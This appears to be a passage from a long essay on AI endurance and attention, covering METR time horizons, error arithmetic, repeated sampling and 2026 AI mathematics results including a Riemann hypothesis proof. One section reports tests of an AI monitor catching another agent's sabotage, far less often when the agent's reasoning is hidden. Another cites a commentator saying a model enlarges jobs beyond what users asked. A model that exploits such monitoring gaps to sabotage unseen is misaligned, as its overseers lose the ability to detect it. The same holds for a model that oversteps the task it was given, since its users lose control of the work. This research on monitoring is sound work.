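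Developers have nevertheless got agents to run for a long time. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a chat application resembling Slack in that time. This is good evidence that a run can last more than a day and still produce something useful. It doesn't show how many such runs fail, or whether the work was as good in hour 30 as in hour one, which is the comparison Mackworth made.

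### The arithmetic of errors

Even a small error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose that each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the result. A task of 100 steps then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at the 99% rate and about 693 steps at the 99.9% rate, so making errors ten times rarer allows a task about ten times longer.

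That improvement can come from a better model or from checking. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but finds and repairs nine out of ten of them, has an effective error rate of 0.1%.

Much routine work consists of independent tasks. A machine that matched invoices with 99.9% reliability would get about 2,000 of the wholesaler's two million wrong, but each mistake would leave the other invoices unaffected. When a machine traces a payment through thirty shell companies, however, one wrong link makes every later link wrong. At 99% reliability per link, it would trace the whole path correctly only 74% of the time.

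### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, where length is the time people need to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

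METR first pays skilled people, mostly programmers and security specialists, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers examine any run that looks like cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results, which can be written as

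P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time people need to complete a task, *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the same curve is 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic said could work for 30 hours, had a 50% horizon of about two hours.

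METR's time horizon does not measure endurance either. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. By this standard, Mackworth's two-hour watch was a one-second task done 7,200 times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

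Time horizons have grown rapidly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could handle tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR revised its set of tasks, it found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

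Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. The revised set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the set provided little evidence of where its limit was. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

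*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful experts' times suggest. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to better people, which might distort the doubling time too.

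*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, addressed the shortage of hard tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at judgement tasks than at coding.

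Larger figures for the newest models often come from extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* discusses an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index and did not time anyone on tasks of that length.

Naam objects that such figures greatly overstate what agents do in real work. On tasks from inside AI companies, he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist might need only a tenth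 of the time. The horizons would still differ by a factor of three or four, plausibly because real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple law for these results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, with minutes measured by human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

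*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. These rates assume that the agent is equally likely to fail at every step. Under that assumption, the task length at which any agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

METR's estimates for three models can be used to test whether machines are tireless and attentive. *tdko's shortform* lists the GPT-5 figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026.

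| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's law | 80% horizon by METR's estimate | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

Ord's law is too optimistic about all three. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which changed its 50% figure for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours, but the change is too small to make the law fit. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, may come closer to the law. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, so the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.25 if the 50% horizon were 16 hours, and lower if it were longer.

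OpenAI's internal results are separate evidence that success falls with task length, but more slowly than Ord's law predicts. Under that law the failure rate is constant, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which predicts a success rate of about 21% on tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents completed 35% of those longer tasks. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 13%.

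The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its success on each kind follows Ord's law exactly, but the two kinds together give an 80% horizon of 43 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. Failures on the first kind lower the overall success rate even on quite short tasks, while successes on the second kind keep it up on long ones.

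METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that Opus 4.5 did better on longer tasks, solving about half of those lasting four to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting two to four hours.

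GPT-6 Astra shows a similar spread when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives it a 50% horizon of 15 seconds on KenKen, a type of number puzzle, and 2.6 hours on a test of monitoring another agent. The overall estimates are 18.7 minutes at 50% and 1.5 minutes at 80%, but they are weak evidence for or against Ord's law because they depend on ten invented sets of long tasks and the assumption that Astra would score zero on all of them.

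If an agent repaired its own mistakes, its success rate would also fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the law predicts. Ord noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly than his model implied, and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier errors. Both explanations may be partly right. But if an agent fails the same task on every attempt, it probably lacks something the task requires rather than being unlucky each time, and a thousand more copies would probably lack it too.

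The shape of the curve matters to anyone who wants dependable work, since few firms would accept a clerk who failed one job in five. By Ord's law, Opus 4.6 would have a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, but extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives about nine seconds. Neither figure deserves much trust. METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, the level of reliability that matters most for a tireless machine, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the answer.

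### Machines that keep watch

Monitoring a training run resembles watching a radar screen, because someone has to look at the model's measurements, perhaps for days, and notice when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of such monitoring tasks, compared with 35% for launching training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This supports Fitts's view that machines should do the monitoring. OpenAI's figure covers whole tasks, so we can't compare it directly with Mackworth's count of missed signals, but agents that fail about a fifth of their monitoring tasks are not yet reliable.

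The tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest why a machine that never gets tired may still miss things. In one, the model had to detect sabotage by another agent, again without writing out its reasoning, and with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 1.5% of innocent cases. It caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the other agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and 54% when it could see only the actions. Every case was a separate question, so nothing had accumulated to distract it. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who missed signals they could easily recognise, Astra missed sabotage it couldn't tell from innocent behaviour, so more patience would not have helped.

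Attention also includes keeping in mind what somebody asked for. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is poor at this, often misjudging what the user wanted and enlarging the job. This is a commentator's judgment, not a measurement, but it describes a fault that a longer time horizon would not reveal.

"Tireless" describes present machines accurately when the work divides into short, separate jobs. A firm can give every invoice to a fresh copy and expect the same quality of work at four in the morning as at noon. The word is less accurate for a single job that has to stay coherent for days, because accumulated text and earlier mistakes can make an agent perform worse. "Attentive" is true in the narrow sense that a machine doesn't daydream, but noticing what matters also requires the competence to recognise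 it.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close human supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. As the agents improve, those mistakes will become rarer, and supervisors will spend longer reading good work to find an occasional bad result. Mackworth's watchers had much the same job, and they were missing a quarter of the signals by the second half hour.

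## Can endurance do the work of insight?

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce insight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. If the same is true of machines, a tireless one could work for a thousand years without having an idea that a person might have in an afternoon. But if endurance can sometimes replace insight, a tireless machine could do some of the work that seems to require human-level intelligence, though it would need more computation.

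### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually create the other two, since researchers who were fast or numerous enough would work out how to build a better mind.

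That argument doesn't apply to a machine that is only tireless, because Bostrom's fast mind starts with everything a human mind can do. Speed and numbers don't replace those abilities, so a million fast dogs would make no progress towards a better mind.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be of a higher quality than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, another being could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with computers, as people long did with pencil and paper. Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog, because a dog isn't an explainer, but he rejects Vinge's idea that some minds might differ from ours as profoundly as ours differ from dogs' minds.

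Deutsch's view is hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too little time. A student who would need nine hundred years to follow a proof may be able to understand it in principle, but that is no use to her. The view also leaves open whether present machines can form explanations slowly or are fast but can't form them at all. Asking about one problem at a time makes progress easier.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

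Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of success. When *p* is one in a billion, a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 billion. If each attempt cost a dollar, reaching 99% would cost $5,000 for the first problem and $4.6 billion for the second. If computing costs kept falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the second would cost only a few thousand dollars after ten years. Cheaper computing can therefore bring some very unlikely solutions within reach, but it doesn't help the dog, whose *p* is zero.

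The formula includes successes that nobody notices. A person or program still has to pick the right answer out of all the wrong ones, and this takes a very reliable checker. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. At *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts yield on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Ten thousand attempts yield the same ratio, so more work doesn't help. The checker's error rate has to be well below *p*, so harder problems need better checkers. A proof checker such as Lean is reliable enough for almost any *p*, but a senior partner reading a stack of draft audit opinions is not.

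*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts when models were much weaker than they are now. One model repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. It repaired 56% in at least one of 250 attempts, and automatic tests could identify the good repairs. On mathematics questions without such a test, choosing an answer by vote or with a second model stopped improving the results after a few hundred attempts, even though more attempts kept producing right answers to questions the model had missed before.

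*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of this. The formula holds for each problem, but a few problems have extremely small values of *p*. These account for most of the failures that remain after many attempts, so success on the whole set rises slowly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Training seemed to make good answers more likely without adding new ones. Both the models and the amount of training were modest, so the result may not hold for the largest systems of 2026.

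Repeated attempts are far more likely to succeed when they can build on one another. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and each attempt at an idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Someone who can test only finished proofs must get all three ideas right at once, which is a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone who can tell when the first idea is right can keep it and look for the second, and needs about 3,000 attempts on average. Experienced mathematicians use judgement to tell whether an unfinished argument is promising. A machine that can do the same is using more than persistence, unless someone has given it an easy test for partial success.

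### Six hundred and fifty failures

Anthropic's first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is an example of such a test. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Besides some well-understood zeros, the function has infinitely many others, and Riemann conjectured that these all lie on the critical line, the vertical line where the real part is one half. If he was right, the count of primes up to *x* never differs from his estimate by much more than the square root of *x*.

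An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but it raised the proven minimum proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to examine them. Its human supervisors did little more than encourage it.

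According to Anthropic's account, which is based on the session's logs, one copy of Claude coordinated the work for 54 hours and did almost no mathematics itself. It gave each subordinate agent a target, earlier reports to read and, usually, a forecast of the outcome. It also required a control case, a related function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake, so a control case can expose a bad idea long before a proof is finished.

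*Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) argues that this was a guided search, in which failures informed later attempts, rather than repeated sampling. That seems right, since 650 independent guesses would be very few for a problem this hard. But Anthropic presents the result as an extension of mathematicians' earlier ideas, and the Oxford number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no path from such methods to the full hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions if they were rare enough.

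### Cleverness without understanding

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, suggested a name for this kind of success in December 2025, as The Decoder reports in *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. By general cleverness he means the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may rely on chance, raw computing power or training data. Such methods can succeed at many tasks, especially when strict tests remove the wrong results. Cleverness and intelligence go together in people, but Tao thinks AI has separated them.

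Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that developers often reduce a model's errors by surrounding it with independent tests, without directly improving its grasp of the subject. The same model might assert that all odd numbers are prime and then answer a hard question more accurately than an expert. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still thought deep conjectures were out of reach for an AI working entirely alone.

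It is hard to tell from a result whether cleverness or intelligence produced it, since mathematicians also improvise with what they have learned. Tao offered something closer to a test in an interview that month, quoted in Understanding AI. He said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or that somebody must find a new connection between two separate areas. Either would count as insight in a person, but the new connection is easier to reach by endurance, because the two areas already exist and a machine can keep trying ways to join them.

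### Proofs that people had already found

Two large projects in the autumn of 2026 needed a great deal of patient work but few new ideas. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents finished in 24 days, more than 600 pages a day on average.

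Klowden and Tao estimate that converting a proof into a formal language takes people five to ten times as long as writing the original proof. This is close to ideal work for a tireless machine because many agents can divide it up, the kernel checks every piece, and the overall argument is known in advance. It still takes more than copying, since published proofs leave gaps for an expert reader to fill. Axiom's agents also found errors in the published arguments, though most were minor. The project is therefore good evidence of competence in a difficult field but very weak evidence of originality.

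### New results from old parts

A machine can also search for a counterexample, a single object that refutes a general claim. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a few lines of polynomials that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture says that a map built from polynomials can always be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. An exception is hard to find but can be checked with algebra. *The tool is not the author* credits Alpöge, who ran the search, rather than the language model he used.

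A tireless searcher can also look where people have stopped looking. Quanta Magazine reported in September that an AI had found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted could not exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Because a person who ignores such a paper could lose years and a machine only some computing time, the machine can make a discovery that an equally able person would never have attempted.

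The disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May needed more than a search through candidates. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than he conjectured. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca explains that every technique in the disproof was already known and that only the combination was new. Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that the model used some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by people, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

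OpenAI's results in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, also used an approach that people had developed. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* notes that OpenAI's approach belongs to a research programme of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working with Claude on a rival proof. According to eChai, Buckmaster said that a mathematician and a model had done in a month what he expected to take years. We can explain that saving of time without supposing a new kind of thought.

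On 6 October OpenAI released its results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints over a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. No mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 research problems, so endurance explains much of the total. It doesn't explain how the model solved any particular problem, and a single prompt left people little chance to supply the ideas.

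The success rate also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model tries thousands of problems, the ones it solves may be those that needed only known methods and that people had not got round to. A few hundred such results would be weaker evidence of machine originality than they seem.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is much harder to dismiss in this way. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis allows zeros off the critical line but keeps them all at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could occur. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this one.

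Number theorists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but those who worked through the actual proof found none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł are good judges of this, because the proof relies partly on techniques they pioneered. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with many of its ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

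A machine with ordinary judgement could find connections that brilliant specialists had missed if it knew many methods and was willing to try combining them. Suppose, for illustration, that number theory contains 1,000 useful techniques and that a specialist has mastered 50 of them. The specialist has 1,225 pairs to consider, while a machine that knows all 1,000 has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

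But endurance can't be the whole explanation. Two techniques can fit together in countless ways, and a proof of this kind uses many techniques in a particular order. A model that tried combinations at random would still be searching. Training must have given it some sense of which combinations were promising, which we would call taste in a mathematician. Tao's second requirement was a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof comes close to meeting it by using hidden connections between old ideas, so it is the best evidence from October that a machine did more than persevere.

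### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge announced it on 20 November in a four-page note, with about 17 million lines of Lean. As thezvi describes it, the note's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The generalized version extends the original to a wider family of functions.

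The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-checked statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. The hypothesis is therefore true, and the remaining questions are how the proof works and who or what came up with its ideas.

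RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns the errors in predicted counts of primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would make these errors unusually large. Alpöge and Claude combine many such errors and show that the total can't rise much above the square-root size in one direction, over long stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. Standard analysis then rules out zeros to the right of the line. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs across it, so there can be none to the left either.

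The estimate uses complicated machinery, but the principle behind it is simple. A positive whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that the proof similarly constructs mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Alpöge traces this to Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which he could make a function vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and finding a substitute was a large part of the problem.

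### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

Alpöge chose the direction. He combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of which was already new, and guided Claude to a corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example involves theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. The proof applies them in a long chain, each serving the same role as one of Stepanov's repeated zeros. Claude proposed that, for primes up to about *X*, the chain should contain about √*X* lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish his fellow mathematicians, and he says there were tens of similar moments.

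The choice of length looks like an insight. Once Alpöge had seen it, he wondered what else the length could have been, and good ideas often seem obvious in hindsight. But Claude may instead have found it by trying and dropping hundreds of other lengths and constructions. A full log of the November work, like the one Anthropic used to describe the August session, would help readers tell which happened.

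Alpöge's contribution was probably essential. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. In a report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and few people knew the surrounding mathematics as well as he did.

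However, Alpöge couldn't follow everything Claude did. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to a limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, a family of symmetrical functions that the proof relies on. According to Hindustan Times, he warned in a footnote that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". A person who supplied all the insight and used a machine only for the labour would normally understand the finished argument, so Alpöge's admission is evidence that some of the ideas were Claude's.

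### Seventeen million lines

The length of the proof seems to show extraordinary endurance, since a person who wrote a hundred lines of Lean every working day would need about 680 years to write its 17 million. But ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports an analysis which found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the code. The rest built tools for it, including a good deal of established theory that nobody had yet put into Lean.

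Much of the code was also unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). At a hundred lines a day, one person would need about three years to write that much. The first version was so long partly because Alpöge and Claude had not tidied it. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge called the code "full of garbage" and said that his widely reported figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof was a joke.

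The short version makes endurance a less convincing explanation of the proof. If the argument had needed 17 million lines, people might have failed to find it because no human life is long enough. Three years is less than many mathematicians have spent on the problem, so they mostly lacked the right idea, not the time to write it down. Claude may still have found that idea through endurance, by exploring far more approaches that failed than a person could.

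Sernau made many of his cuts by expanding the definitions into one long, flat argument, removing redundant steps and compressing the result. This is patient work that suits a machine. But some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that avoided the reasoning about a conjecture of Harry Vandiver. Claude therefore improved the mathematics as well as shortening the code.

### What nobody yet understands

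Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what the proof is. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), also distinguishes having a proof from understanding it. He borrows a comparison from Daniel Litt, who imagined mathematics as a library containing every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found the book containing the proof, and now everyone can try to read it.

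Calegari later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. The size of the search space supports the reader. A single page of 2,000 characters, drawn from 30 letters and symbols, could contain about 10²⁹⁵⁴ different texts, far too many for anyone to find a proof by checking them one by one, however tireless they were. Alpöge and Claude needed a great deal of guidance about where to look, whether or not either of them could have explained it.

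Several people are now trying to read the book. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the central argument in 15 steps, with help from three AI systems. According to Root.cz, his account reveals a surprising connection between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves. The 22 November version of his account ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other groups have produced accounts of more than 1,100 pages each, largely with AI. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 2 December that, according to Maynard, no human yet fully understood the proof.

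Opinions about its originality are therefore provisional. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Other experts could not understand the outline in Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

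The selection problem that weakens the October results is much less serious here, because Alpöge and Claude solved a problem that others had chosen for its difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the mathematical result to watch for. In a remark quoted by thezvi, he said that one could previously wonder whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

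In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede reject the achievement on other grounds. They propose that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, the Lean code was not yet a proof in November. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but it concerns what readers gain from an argument, not how anyone found it. A page left by a dead genius might contain a brilliant idea even if nobody living could follow it. And if Rubinstein completes his explanation, the same argument would become a proof by their definition without any change in what Claude had done.

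Radziwiłł's complaint is more practical. He told Quanta Magazine that the aim of mathematics is to answer the question "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and he thinks this result doesn't answer it at all. Tao had described the same weakness at a congress in July. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said that AI was good at finding and verifying proofs, but people still had trouble explaining the proofs to one another. He also said that AI succeeds in mathematics largely because people have spent centuries building clear definitions and mature theories for it to use.

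Mathematicians call that work theory building, and it is where the case for machine insight is weakest. Nobody could subtract three from two until someone had the concept of a negative number, and no amount of practice with positive numbers would have supplied the answer. The known results of 2026 mostly combine existing concepts. The Riemann proof clearly contains new arguments, and there are signs that its method is useful elsewhere. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to further families of zeta functions, although the extension assumes three results from the literature. But nobody has yet identified a concept in the proof that number theorists would teach for its own sake, and they will have to read much more of it before they can rule one out.

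## Do present systems pass the tests proposed for general intelligence?

A machine could lead the world in mathematics without being able to remember what a colleague said last week. General intelligence is supposed to be broader than skill in one field. Researchers have looked for it in three ways, with conflicting results. They have given machines the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, put them in unfamiliar settings to see how fast they learn, and surveyed everything they can already do.

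### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century and recorded which scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is based on these patterns and divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and each of these into narrower ones. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues turned the theory into an examination for machines. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the marks, and defined AGI as a score of 100%, which is meant to match a well-educated adult. Many of the questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, are easy for such a person.

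The questions test each ability separately because a machine can often use a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot remember yesterday's meeting can still answer questions about it if somebody pastes in the minutes, and only a test of memory would reveal the weakness.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
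| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's because it improved in seven of the ten abilities tested. It did not improve in the other three, including storing memories, where both models scored zero. The tests of that ability include recalling a story and applying someone's corrections in later conversations without a reminder.

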